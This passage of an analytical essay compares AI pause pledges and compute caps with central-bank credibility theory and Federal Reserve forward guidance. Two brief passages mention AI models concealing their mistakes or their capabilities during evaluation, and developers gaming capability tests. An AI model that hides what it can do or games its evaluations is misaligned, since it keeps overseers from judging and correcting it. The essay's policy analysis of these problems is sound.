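
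The six-week delay gains only a few days because Anthropic's staff and models keep finding better algorithms while the run waits, and the run benefits from them when it starts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this stock of unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that it can lead to a sudden burst of progress later and that China could steal it in the meantime. Likewise, a 14-day wait delays the milestones by much less than 14 days for each new model, because researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

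Lifland describes the estimates for the waits as highly uncertain medians and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. All four figures also come from one group, which favours the compute cap. But even if the true effect of the delay were five times larger, it would be about two weeks. Amodei still calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over its rivals while the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

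### Conditions against quantities

People who think AI development should go slower disagree about what should set the pace. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. In the weeks around Amodei's essay, the debate narrowed to two answers.

One approach is pacing by safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company must present one before it deploys a model, and if outside auditors find it unconvincing, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Amodei's proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security improve to match, also makes the speed of development depend on a condition.

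The other option is to cap compute. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log and classify every job on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute on research to make models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under the proposal it would cut research to roughly a fifth and shift most of the difference to serving customers. The pace of development would then depend on how much compute goes to research, whatever the latest tests show.

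The main advantage of a condition is that it slows a company only when there is a reason to. A developer that makes real progress on safety can carry on, which rewards the work. A cap holds back careful and careless companies alike, even in months when nothing dangerous is happening.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on contested judgements, under heavy pressure to let companies proceed. Westover expects companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" as a result. Westover also argues that even a perfect test would come too late, and compares relying on safety cases to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work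 less well than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal the research behind a nearly dangerous model before any deployment decision.

Westover's point is that it is hard to trust a company that says it will stop once the situation becomes dangerous, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. This connects the dispute to time inconsistency. Under a cap, the developer starts making sacrifices on the first day, so it never has outsiders' trust while the whole sacrifice still lies ahead. The company could still gain by lifting the cap on any day, but outsiders see it resist that temptation month after month and can adjust their trust accordingly. With a safety case, they may learn nothing about the company's resolve until the first serious refusal.

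A company that cuts research under Larsen and Dean's plan has more compute to sell to customers, which offsets some of the loss, while a company that halts a model earns nothing from it.

The cap also depends on terms that can be disputed. Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" research is hard to define precisely, and they count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. A company under a cap would have an incentive to relabel its research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand deliberate relabelling, and estimate that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Disputes over how to classify research are still easier to settle than disputes over whether a model is safe. Misclassifying one job in a thousand changes the total only slightly, whereas a mistake about one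 safety case may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Gan found that if the company keeps these shares constant, it loses little by committing to them before it knows how useful safety research will be, unless safety work also makes models more capable. That exception complicates the proposal because it covers the work that Larsen and Dean find hardest to classify.

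Gan's results weaken the case for the cap in another way. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. But Gan's model assumes that the regulator sets a deadline for each new capability, which rules out the long slowdown that the cap's supporters want.

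The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, even though its decisions would be contested, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement. Westover's ideal is a purely conditional approach, in which a competent team would continually decide how much research is wise. But Westover recommends limits such as a cap or a six-month lag, because no one could agree on such a team or write it into law. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post from the same group, rates caps as similar to or slightly better than waits before internal use, and treats a combination of the two as ideal.

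Specifying a quantity also doesn't remove the need for inspection. To confirm even Anthropic's 14-day wait, an auditor would have to check that no internal job was running the new model for the forbidden purpose and that the company had no undisclosed computers. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing needs this kind of accounting. Until it exists, outsiders have to take a developer's precise number largely on trust.

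### When the date arrives too early

A pause with a fixed end date can easily end before the danger has passed. Suppose that on the thirteenth day of a 14-day wait, evaluators find that the new model is hiding its mistakes. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic may still use the model to build the next one, unless its safety framework forbids this or it decides not to. The wait gives evaluators time to find the problem, but the pledge would need a condition to require Anthropic to act on what they found.

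The Federal Reserve dealt with this by twice extending its date before it arrived. It could do so easily because it wanted low rates to continue. An AI developer has to give something up to extend a pause, so its promise weakens when it comes up for renewal. A company that finds in January that its security is still not good enough must decide again whether to hold back its next model, without a promise committing it to do so.

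A badly chosen date can also waste the pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, because nobody knows when the critical period will come. A company that stops too early learns little about the danger, and may have no more time, or even less, when that period comes. The essay recommends adjustable brakes, such as a cap that rises at a rate people can change. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit leads to rapid progress later only if someone lifts it suddenly and developers can then catch up to where they would have been. A pause that ends gradually, or that stops software research as well as training runs, should leave less to catch up on.

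Conditions can expire early too. By March 2014 unemployment had almost reached 6.5 per cent, but the recovery was incomplete. Millions of people still wanted more work, and inflation was still too low. The committee had only promised not to raise the rate before unemployment fell to that level, so it was free to keep waiting, but people could no longer use the threshold to judge how long it would wait.

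A cap set as a percentage of compute allows more research as a company's total compute grows. Suppose a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research accepts a 15 per cent cap, and its total compute doubles every year. At first the cap cuts research compute by more than three-quarters. After two years the company has four times as much compute, and 15 per cent of that equals 60 per cent of its original total, so it can do almost as much research as before without breaking the cap. One of Westover's suggested versions avoids this by limiting research to 10 per cent of what companies spend at the end of 2026, an amount that does not grow with the company.

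A promise could instead combine a date with a condition, so that the pause lasts at least six weeks and ends only when somebody has confirmed that the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic's delay roughly does this, but the company has not stated the condition. If it starts its pretraining run in January, it will have kept to its six-week minimum, but unless it also publishes the standard of security and alignment it was waiting for, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it met that standard or just reached the end of the six weeks.

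## What does a vague trigger do to a promise?

Without a published standard for ending Anthropic's pretraining delay, neither critics nor the company will be able to show whether the run started too soon. A vague condition protects a developer that breaks its promise, but it also prevents an honest developer from proving that it kept its promise.

### Four kinds of vagueness

Some pledges contain undefined words. xAI's 2025 framework stated that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it posed "material and unjustifiable" risks. Two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risks were unjustifiable, because they valued its benefits differently. Even if they agreed that the risks were unjustifiable, the word "may" would leave xAI free to keep the system running. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which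 quotes these phrases, scored all twelve developers it assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. The frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions.

Other pledges are worded fairly clearly but depend on something testers cannot measure well. Meta's 2025 promise to stop developing a dangerous model, for example, applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat in question, meaning that attackers could succeed with the model and would fail without it. To apply this test, Meta would have to know what a determined group could do with textbooks, search engines and other companies' models, and it cannot stage the attack to find out.

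A pledge can also leave open who decides. OpenAI's 2025 framework was clearer about this than most. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make recommendations, but the company's leaders could decide without the group, and the board could overrule the leaders. Many other frameworks don't make clear who has the final say. People can accept vague words if they know who will interpret them. Judges often decide whether somebody took "reasonable" care, for example, and a company can use their past decisions to predict the next one. Outsiders have no similar record for AI frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation.

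Finally, a pledge can lack an exit condition. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in frontier development and accepted that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, objected in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that the company had supplied none of these rules. Hahn asked how well researchers would have to understand the inner workings of AI systems before development could resume, and who would check. The lack of an exit condition also weakens the trigger, because managers who cannot tell whether a pause will last a month or five years have more reason to argue against starting it.

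### "Substantial further progress"

In December 2020, the Federal Reserve made a promise with a vague trigger. It was buying $120 billion of bonds a month to keep long-term borrowing cheap during the pandemic, and it promised to continue at that pace or faster "until substantial further progress has been made" towards maximum employment and stable prices. It later published an account of its officials' attempts to apply this trigger.

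The committee chose the vague wording deliberately. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for that month, officials expected to make a broad, qualitative judgement without numerical thresholds. Some wanted to compensate by telling the public well in advance when the economy was getting close to meeting the condition.

Christopher Waller, who joined the committee that month, later recalled in *Reflections on Monetary Policy in 2021* (Waller, 2022) that officials had differed about how much progress was substantial and how to measure it. He had chosen to look at the unemployment rate and the number of new jobs. The Federal Reserve minutes from July 2021 show that officials generally thought the economy had not yet met the standard, especially on employment. Several doubted that the job market of early 2020 was still the right benchmark, because the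 pandemic might have changed the job market for good.

By September most officials agreed that inflation had met its half of the test or soon would. They disagreed about employment, although they all had the same figures, including the unemployment rate, job openings, wage growth and the share of the population in work. The Federal Reserve minutes record that "a number of" participants thought the economy had not yet made substantial further progress, and that "a number of other participants" thought it had. In an October speech, Waller said he considered the employment test met. He pointed out that 9 of 15 labour market indicators were better than in February 2020 or nearly as good (Federal Reserve, 2021), but a colleague who disagreed could have pointed to the other six.

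The first job figures were also wrong. Waller (2022), in *Lessons Learned on Normalizing Monetary Policy*, noted that they showed 1.4 million new jobs between August and December 2021, which statisticians had revised to nearly 2.9 million by February 2022. He had wanted to start reducing the purchases in September if the summer's job reports were strong, but the August report showed 235,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 750,000. He believes the committee would have acted sooner if it had seen the revised figures. A precise trigger, such as a given number of new jobs, would have been met late for the same reason.

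The committee began to reduce its purchases in November 2021, sped up the reduction in December and finished in March 2022. It kept its promise, but the promise would have been hard to break. Given the split in September, the committee could have started then, or probably waited until the new year, and no one could have proved that it had ignored its own test. In January 2021 the typical bond dealer had expected the reduction to start in early 2022.

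Waller's main regret was that the test had been too strict. Inflation had passed 6 per cent by the end of 2021, and he thought the condition might have forced the committee to keep rates low for longer than was wise. The test was strict despite its vague wording because purchases continued by default until enough officials were convinced that progress had been substantial, so any doubt about the wording or the data was a reason to keep buying. Doubt also favours continuing under most pause pledges, because development goes on until somebody is convinced that a model is dangerous.

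Although the Federal Reserve's words were vague, everyone knew who would interpret them. At most twelve people could vote, their votes were public, and the minutes showed roughly how the wider group had divided. The committee also gave the advance notice it had discussed, announcing in September that a reduction in its bond purchases "may soon be warranted". By late December, before the committee had changed its own interest rate, the rate on two-year government debt had risen from about 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. An AI developer that decides a model is below a threshold may publish its reasoning, but it does not usually publish how many of its staff disagreed.

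### What private information does to a clear rule

Waller and his colleagues worked from public statistics, but *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) imagines a case in which a key figure is private. The money supply is growing faster than the central bank had planned. The bank explains that people want to hold more money than usual, so the extra money will sit in their accounts and will not push up prices. Its critics reply that it is creating inflation to boost employment. Nobody outside the bank can settle the argument, because only the bank knows its own forecast of how much money people want to hold.

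Canzoneri assumes that the bank is tempted to surprise the public with inflation, as in Barro and Gordon's model, and adds the bank's private forecast. If the public always accepted the bank's explanation, the bank could claim a rise in the demand for money whenever it wanted a surprise. The public therefore cannot always accept the explanation, so even an honest bank falls under suspicion when it is doing its job. A clearer rule does not solve this. "Create extra money only when people want to hold more of it" is precise, but outsiders cannot check whether the bank has followed it.

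A capability threshold can be precise and still hard to check. If only the developer sees the full test results, outsiders who see it continue cannot tell whether the model stayed below the threshold or the company broke its pledge. *What Kind of Transparency?* studies a central bank with a similar temptation and similar private information, where the public infers what the bank knows from its visible policy. Outsiders can read a developer's decisions in the same way, but they learn little from a decision to continue unless they already trust the developer to stop when the results are bad.

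The central bank's critics can also check its claims more easily than the developer's critics can. Inflation figures come out every month, so if a bank keeps claiming unusual demand for money while prices rise, people will eventually stop believing it. If a developer continues past a threshold and no disaster follows, that may be because the model was harmless or because the world was lucky.

### Who gains from being unclear?

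Some economists think policymakers may want the public to be confused. *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (Cukierman and Meltzer, 1986) describes a policymaker with political motives who likes the boost from surprise money growth and dislikes inflation. The weights the policymaker puts on these two concerns shift unpredictably over time. The policymaker knows the current weights, but the public has to infer them from past money growth.

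If the policymaker controls the money supply precisely, the public soon notices when priorities change and adjusts, so no further surprise is possible. If control is loose, people cannot tell a change of priorities from an accident, so they learn more slowly. The policymaker can then create surprises when an economic boost matters most and accept the opposite surprises later, when inflation is the greater worry. Cukierman and Meltzer conclude that a policymaker may choose looser control than it could have. In *Credibility, Ambiguity and Asymmetric Information with Wage/Price Stickiness*, Levine and Pearlman extend the model to an economy with overlapping wage contracts and still find a role for ambiguity.

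The model applies only when priorities shift, and AI developers' priorities do shift, for example when a rival releases a better model or investors want to see revenue. A developer that expects this may prefer a pledge loose enough that nobody quickly notices when its priorities change, even if it has no plan to break the pledge when it writes it. Ambiguity also has a disadvantage for Cukierman and Meltzer's policymaker, because the public is as slow to notice a turn towards caution as a turn away from it.

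Jia and Wu's work on average inflation targeting is more favourable to ambiguity. Their central bank has the same goals as its citizens, and it gives in to the temptation to announce an average target and then quietly follow its ordinary one. They use simulations to ask whether people find out. Each person has a theory that the bank is either following its ordinary target or averaging over two, three or four periods. People use their theories and imperfect private signals to estimate current inflation and output. They then meet in pairs, and the one whose estimate was further off adopts the other's theory.

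People who believe the bank is averaging survive even though it isn't, because those who know it isn't make mistakes too. The latter assume that everyone thinks as they do, so they misjudge how the believers' expectations affect prices.

If the bank announces a three-period average, people can believe either that or the ordinary target. If the bank doesn't specify the number of periods, someone who gives up on three can switch to two and still believe the announcement. On average across 1,000 simulations, the vague announcement kept more believers than any of the precise ones, and after the first few periods it also left society better off. The results were similar when the bank was vague about other features of its policy, unless the believers' views were extreme or almost the same as the ordinary target.

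Jia and Wu's model defines credibility as the share of people who believe the bank, even though the bank never does what it announced. A developer could win believers in the same way, since a worried engineer may take "severe risk" to cover a great deal while an investor takes it to cover almost nothing, and both are satisfied with the pledge. But the deception in the model helps the public only because the bank shares the public's aims, and a developer's aims partly differ from the public's. The people in the model also test their theories in every period. A pledge whose trigger has never been met gives people nothing to test, so they could go on believing it until the developer was supposed to pause.

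Jia and Wu built their model to explain real behaviour. When Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell announced the policy, he said "we are not tying ourselves to a particular mathematical formula". Inflation forecasts then diverged among both the bank's own officials and professional forecasters. Jia and Wu think the vague announcement may have contributed to the forecasters' disagreement, although the pandemic and the inflation that followed would surely have divided them anyway.

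### The zone of ambiguity

The hardest problem for AI pledges so far has been measurement. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy revision that removed its promise to pause, it admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not determine whether they had crossed it.

Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models could pass most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about pathogens without being much help to a novice in a laboratory, so the scores were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results remained unclear, partly because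 such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

As a precaution, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in these cases, which it had first activated in May 2025. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes act on an unclear trigger. But the company reported that those safeguards had been feasible at a reasonable cost. Stopping a model's development would have been far more expensive, so we can't tell from these cases what Anthropic would do if it were equally unsure whether its policy required a halt.

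Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found that its own uncertainty made its case unconvincing, because the evidence that had led it to add safeguards was too weak to persuade anyone who wanted proof of danger first.

### Who has to prove what?

An invented example shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold for helping novices to make biological weapons. A test gives a positive result for 80 per cent of models that have crossed it and 30 per cent of models that have not. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed the threshold, and 80 of those test positive, as do 270 of the other 900. A model with one positive result therefore has an 80 in 350 chance of having crossed the threshold, or 23 per cent. The table repeats the calculation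 for models that keep testing positive.

| Positive results in a row | Models that have crossed | Models that have not | Chance that such a model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| 2 | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| 3 | 51 | 24 | 68% |

Suppose two developers use this threshold and this test. One has promised to pause if a model is more likely than not to have crossed, so it can carry on until the third positive result. The other has promised to pause unless the chance is below 5 per cent, so it must pause even before testing, when the chance is 10 per cent. A negative result would lower the chance to 3 per cent and let it continue.

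Neither promise is obviously right. With a single test, the strict developer stops 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also 30 per cent of the harmless ones. With three tests, the lenient developer stops fewer than 3 per cent of the harmless models but misses almost half of the dangerous ones.

Changing the threshold makes less difference in this example. If the lenient developer adopted a lower threshold, one that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of having crossed, it would have to pause after two positive results instead of three, still much later than the strict developer. The burden of proof can matter more than the threshold, though companies and their critics argue a good deal about where thresholds should be. A pledge that sets a threshold without specifying how sure the developer must be leaves much of the decision open.

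The table also assumes that each test makes its mistakes independently, and quick biology tests probably don't. If one test gives a false alarm because its questions reward book learning, a similar test will probably give one too. In the extreme case, the second and third results add nothing, and the chance stays at 23 per cent after any number of tests. That is too high to call the model safe and too low to call it dangerous, much like the position that Anthropic described. The lenient developer would then never pause, and the strict one could not resume without a better test.

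### In defence of vague triggers

A good reason to leave a trigger somewhat vague is that nobody can write a precise one for an unforeseen danger. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate computers. The company deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined until it knew more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave most of the developers it scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A promise to pause for any "severe" danger is vague, but it would cover a danger missing from the list.

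In *Communicating Policy under Uncertainty*, Drautzburg, Livshits and Nakajima (2026) model a central bank that chooses how large a penalty it will face for breaking its promise about interest rates. In their preliminary results, a firm promise is less desirable when surprises in demand are larger, because the bank then needs to move its rate more. They also find that promises about inflation work better than promises about the interest rate. An AI developer might likewise do better to promise a result, such as keeping novices from getting useful weapons advice, than to promise a particular action whatever happens.

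A precise test is also easier to game. A developer that knows exactly which questions count can train its model to do badly on them, or test a version just before the one that would fail. The model itself may conceal what it can do. A developer that defines its own terms can also make them easy to meet. Anthropic considered making its policy more precise by setting its higher safeguards at a level that would be easy to reach, but rejected this because it would defeat the policy's purpose.

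Precise triggers can also go out of date as people learn more. A 2023 pledge to pause when a model passed the quick biology tests would have forced a halt over scores that Anthropic no longer considers strong evidence of danger. Waller drew a similar lesson from 2021. He still supports publishing criteria, but in language flexible enough for the committee to respond when conditions change.

These arguments justify some loose wording and some freedom to revise a test, but not a failure to name who judges whether the trigger has been met. Naming that judge matters more when a danger is unforeseen, because the written rules will help less. The case for leaving the exit condition open is better, because a developer can hardly specify in advance how to fix a problem it has not yet encountered. Even so, it could commit to publishing an exit condition soon after a pause begins.

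In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005), Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe studied how much freedom to give a central bank. They assume that society agrees on its aims and can write binding rules for the bank. They also assume that the bank knows more about the economy than the public does and is tempted to create surprise inflation. Freedom lets the bank use what it knows, but also lets it give in to temptation. They found that the best rule is a cap on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. The stronger the temptation, the tighter the cap should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

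An AI developer knows a great deal that outsiders don't, which is a reason to give it discretion, but it also has a strong temptation to continue. The cap deals with this by restricting the bank only in the direction it is tempted to go. A pause pledge could work the same way, with precise conditions that always require a pause and vague ones that allow the developer to pause sooner. The developer could then respond to an unforeseen danger, but it could not use vague wording to excuse itself from a pause. However, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe's cap relies on a society that can impose it and on inflation figures that everyone can see, and most pause pledges have neither kind of support.

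## Can reputation enforce a promise?

No outside authority enforces most pause pledges, so a developer that keeps one when it would rather not is probably protecting its reputation. Economists call it reputational enforcement when a promiser keeps its word to avoid losing future trust. In a one-period model, a central bank always gains by breaking a promise of zero inflation that people believe. Barro and Gordon extended the model to repeated interactions between the bank and the public, and worked out how strong a promise the bank's reputation could support.

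### The strongest promise that holds

If the bank did what people expected last period, they believe its promise for this one. If it did something else, they expect the high inflation rate b/a for one period and then trust the bank again. The bank counts a loss next period as q times the same loss now, where q is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient bank.

Suppose the bank promises zero inflation, with a = 1 and b = 2 as before. If it breaks the promise, it gains 2 now. Next period people expect 2 per cent inflation, the bank delivers it, and its loss is 2 instead of 0. Discounted to today, that loss is 2q, which is always less than 2, so the promise fails however patient the bank is. With q = 0.9 it fails narrowly, because the discounted loss is 1.8 and the gain is 2.

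A less ambitious promise does better. Suppose the bank promises inflation of π instead of zero. Its gain from breaking the promise and choosing b/a is

(a/2)(b/a − π)²

and the cost of one period of distrust is

q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²]

As π rises from zero, the gain from cheating falls straight away while the cost hardly moves. The best promise that holds is the one where the two are equal. Dividing both by (a/2)(b/a − π) leaves b/a − π = q(b/a + π), and so

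π* = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With a = 1 and b = 2, the best promise that reputation can enforce is inflation of about 0.11 per cent if q is 0.9, and 0.67 per cent if q is 0.5. The bank's loss each period is then about 0.006 or 0.22, compared with 2 when nobody believes the promise. Reputation supports a weaker promise than the ideal one, and the promise must be weaker still if the promiser cares less about the future. A developer whose reputation could support a 14-day wait would gain little by announcing an indefinite halt, because people who understood its position would expect it to keep developing.

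The result depends on how long the distrust lasts. With q = 0.9, a second period of distrust would raise the loss from cheating from 1.8 to 3.42, and the promise of zero inflation would hold. If people never forgave, it would hold whenever q was at least 0.5. Longer punishments always look better in the basic model, because a bank keeps any promise that the threat of punishment can enforce, so the punishment is never carried out. But Barro and Gordon point out that people cannot always tell a breach from bad luck. They will then sometimes punish a bank that kept its word, so the best punishment is probably limited in length. Similarly, when a trigger is vague, an AI developer's audience cannot always tell whether the developer broke its pledge. Barro and Gordon also admit that they have no satisfactory way to predict how long a real public would punish a breach.

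They then let the benefit of surprise inflation vary from one period to the next. In quiet times, their bank sometimes delivers less inflation than people expect, which keeps expectations low even though it does the bank some harm at the time. In a war or other emergency, when surprise inflation is most useful, it delivers more than people expect. In effect, the bank builds credibility in quiet times and uses it up in emergencies. This may be sensible for a central bank, but a pause pledge needs the opposite pattern because it applies only in an emergency.

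Barro and Gordon also expect the discount factor, q, to fall during a war, and a developer in a close race has a similar reason to care less about next year. In *A Generic Model of Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Reputation*, Grossman finds that the power of reputation depends on the government's prospects for survival and on how the public remembers. A company that may not exist in two years therefore has little reason to protect its reputation.

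### Imitating a trustworthy bank

The model so far assumes that everybody knows what the bank wants. In practice, people are unsure whether the bank is bound by its word or keeps it only while doing so is in its interest. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) adds this doubt to the theory, and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) works through a version simple enough to follow with a calculator.

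Barro assumes two types of bank. A committed bank always delivers zero inflation. An uncommitted bank does whatever suits it, but it knows that a single burst of inflation will permanently reveal that it is uncommitted, so it imitates the committed bank for a while. Each period of low inflation makes the public a little more confident that the bank is committed, which increases what the bank can gain from surprise inflation. Eventually the uncommitted bank takes that gain. It is certain to do so in the last period, because its reputation will no longer matter afterward.

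The table applies Barro's formulas to the last five periods, with an interest rate of 10 per cent a period. Each row assumes that the bank has kept its word so far.

| Periods left | Public's confidence that the bank is committed | Chance that an uncommitted bank keeps its word this period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 53% |
| 4 | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 17% | 46% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 55% | 0% |

The public's confidence rises elevenfold while the uncommitted bank becomes steadily less reliable. People are right to think better of a bank that has behaved well, since some uncommitted banks would have revealed themselves by now. But a good record is least reliable in the final period, when the public most wants to rely on it.

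An AI developer's record consists mostly of small promises, such as publishing a test report or waiting two weeks. A developer that intended to race ahead at the decisive moment would have good reason to keep all of them. If it thinks the next model will settle who wins, it has reached its last period, and in Barro's model the chance that it keeps its word is then zero. Barro also notes that the simpler reputation mechanism of the 1983 model fails completely if everyone knows when the last period will come and what the central bank wants. The bank will cheat in the last period, so it has no reputation to protect in the period before and will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

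The committed bank incurs a loss because impostors exist. With a = 1 and b = 2, people expect 0.9 per cent inflation in every row of the table, but the committed bank delivers zero. Its loss is 1.8 a period, nearly as bad as having no credibility. Backus and Driffill use this to explain why a government that is serious about bringing inflation down can still cause a recession. A developer that would honour its pledge has the same problem, because legislators and staff who have dealt with other developers will only partly believe it.

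An honest promiser can sometimes distinguish itself from impostors by doing something early that they would lose too much by copying. John Vickers found an outcome in which the public can tell the types apart by their behavior, and *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information* reconciles it with the imitation that Backus and Driffill, and also Barro, found. By this test, Anthropic's suspension of some training in the summer of 2026 is good evidence of commitment only if a less committed company would have refused to do the same. Such a company might well have suspended training for a few weeks after two embarrassing incidents.

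Some historical evidence fits the theory. In *The Rise, Fall, and Stabilization of US Inflation*, King and Lu fitted a model with two types of policymaker, those who can commit and those who cannot, to American inflation from 1969 to 2005. They used surveys of professional forecasters to track what people believed. They conclude that policymakers could not commit before 1980 but could afterwards, and that the public learned which type it faced. Because this evidence covers only one country and one major change of regime, other explanations fit it too, including the possibility that policymakers simply made mistakes in the 1970s.

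### A pause in numbers

In an example with invented figures, a developer's trigger has fired, and the developer would gain 10 once by breaking its pledge to pause. Its reputation is worth 2 a quarter, through easier recruitment, loyal customers and friendlier legislators, and it values each quarter at 0.9 times the one before. If everyone notices the breach and nobody ever forgives it, the developer loses 2 × 0.9 next quarter, 2 × 0.81 the quarter after, and so on, for a total of 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. This is more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps the pledge.

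| What happens after a breach | Gain | Expected cost | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone notices, and trust never returns | 10 | 18 | Yes |
| Outsiders notice only half the time | 10 | 9 | No |
| Everyone notices, but a race cuts the weight on each later quarter to 0.8 | 10 | 8 | No |
| Everyone notices, but trust returns after a year | 10 | 6.2 | No |
| Everyone notices, but trust returns after two years | 10 | 10.3 | Yes, barely |

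The developer is equally honest in every row, but its audience's attention and memory vary, as does the closeness of its rivals. For the pledge to hold with a weight of 0.9, outsiders must notice a breach at least 56 per cent of the time. Late discovery also weakens the pledge, because the loss from a scandal that breaks six quarters late is only 9.6 in today's terms.

A weight of 0.9 a quarter amounts to an interest rate of about 52 per cent a year, which a company's accountants would find strangely high. At 10 per cent a year, the same permanent loss of reputation would come to about 83, enough to enforce the pledge easily. A weight of 0.9 makes sense only if the developer doubts that its reputation will matter for long, perhaps because a rival may overtake it or because the whole industry may look different in three years, as many people in AI expect. Whether reputation can hold a developer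 to its pledge therefore depends a good deal on how fast the developer expects the world to change.

The gain from breaking the pledge matters as much as the loss of reputation. If carrying on were worth 20, which was the sincere developer's net loss from stopping in the earlier example, the pledge would fail in every row. A steady 2 a quarter is also a generous value for the good name of a developer that expects to win the race by breaking its word, since it might need the goodwill less afterwards.

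### Does a broken promise weaken the next one?

All of this assumes that people withdraw their trust. *Living Up to Expectations* (Cole, Martinez-Garcia and Sims, 2023) is the broadest attempt to measure how much attention the public pays to central bank guidance. Its model divides households into those who understand the economy and act on the bank's announcements and those who project past figures forward. The paper estimates the first group's share in the G7 countries and Spain, mostly from 1990 to 2022, using economic data and surveys of professional forecasters.

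Over the whole period, the share was around half in most of the countries and much lower in Japan. When the estimate was repeated over successive windows of 69 quarters (just over 17 years), the share fell in every country. By the end, the same American guidance raised output and inflation only about two-thirds as much as it had at the start. Central banks used guidance most heavily during the years in which it became less effective.

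The study's design cannot show that broken promises caused the decline, though it looks like a reputation wearing out. The first window ends in 2007 and the last begins in 2005, so for each country the study compares little more than two separate periods. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have also shared a central bank since 1999. A shared cause, such as years of near-zero interest rates, could explain a decline in all eight economies at least as well as any one bank's conduct. Cole and colleagues also caution that they measure how many people react to announcements, which is not quite the same as how many believe them. Better data may not settle whether broken promises were the cause, because central banks have abandoned explicit guidance only a handful of times, usually during a larger upheaval.

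*Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (September 2026) points the other way, arguing that public doubt about the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank has largely gone. The two findings are compatible if people trust a bank to control inflation but discount what it says about next year's interest rate. Sutherland (2026), in *Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic*, treats these as separate kinds of credibility and notes that a bank facing unexpected inflation may have to damage one to protect the other. An AI developer could likewise give up its reputation for restraint to keep its reputation for competence.

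Companies that forecast their own profits give researchers a much larger sample. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Is Silence Golden?*, studied 96 companies that publicly gave up quarterly profit forecasts between October 2000 and January 2006. Their shares lost 4.8 per cent on average over the three days around the announcement. The shares had already been doing badly, so investors may have been reacting to bad news they suspected the companies were withholding. Still, Call, Melessa and Volant (2024) found that some companies kept issuing forecasts largely because they expected investors to punish them for stopping.

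How a company goes back on its word also affects its credibility. Marshall and Skinner (2022), in *Forecast Withdrawals and Reporting Reputation*, studied managers whose forecasts had become badly wrong. When managers openly withdrew the forecast, their companies' share prices fell immediately, but investors found these managers more credible once they resumed giving guidance. Managers who revised the forecast or said nothing gained no such credibility. Investors do not punish every withdrawal, however. According to *Management Guidance Withdrawals During the Pandemic* (2021), neither the stock market nor analysts penalised companies for withdrawing guidance as such, since everyone could see why the future had become hard to predict.

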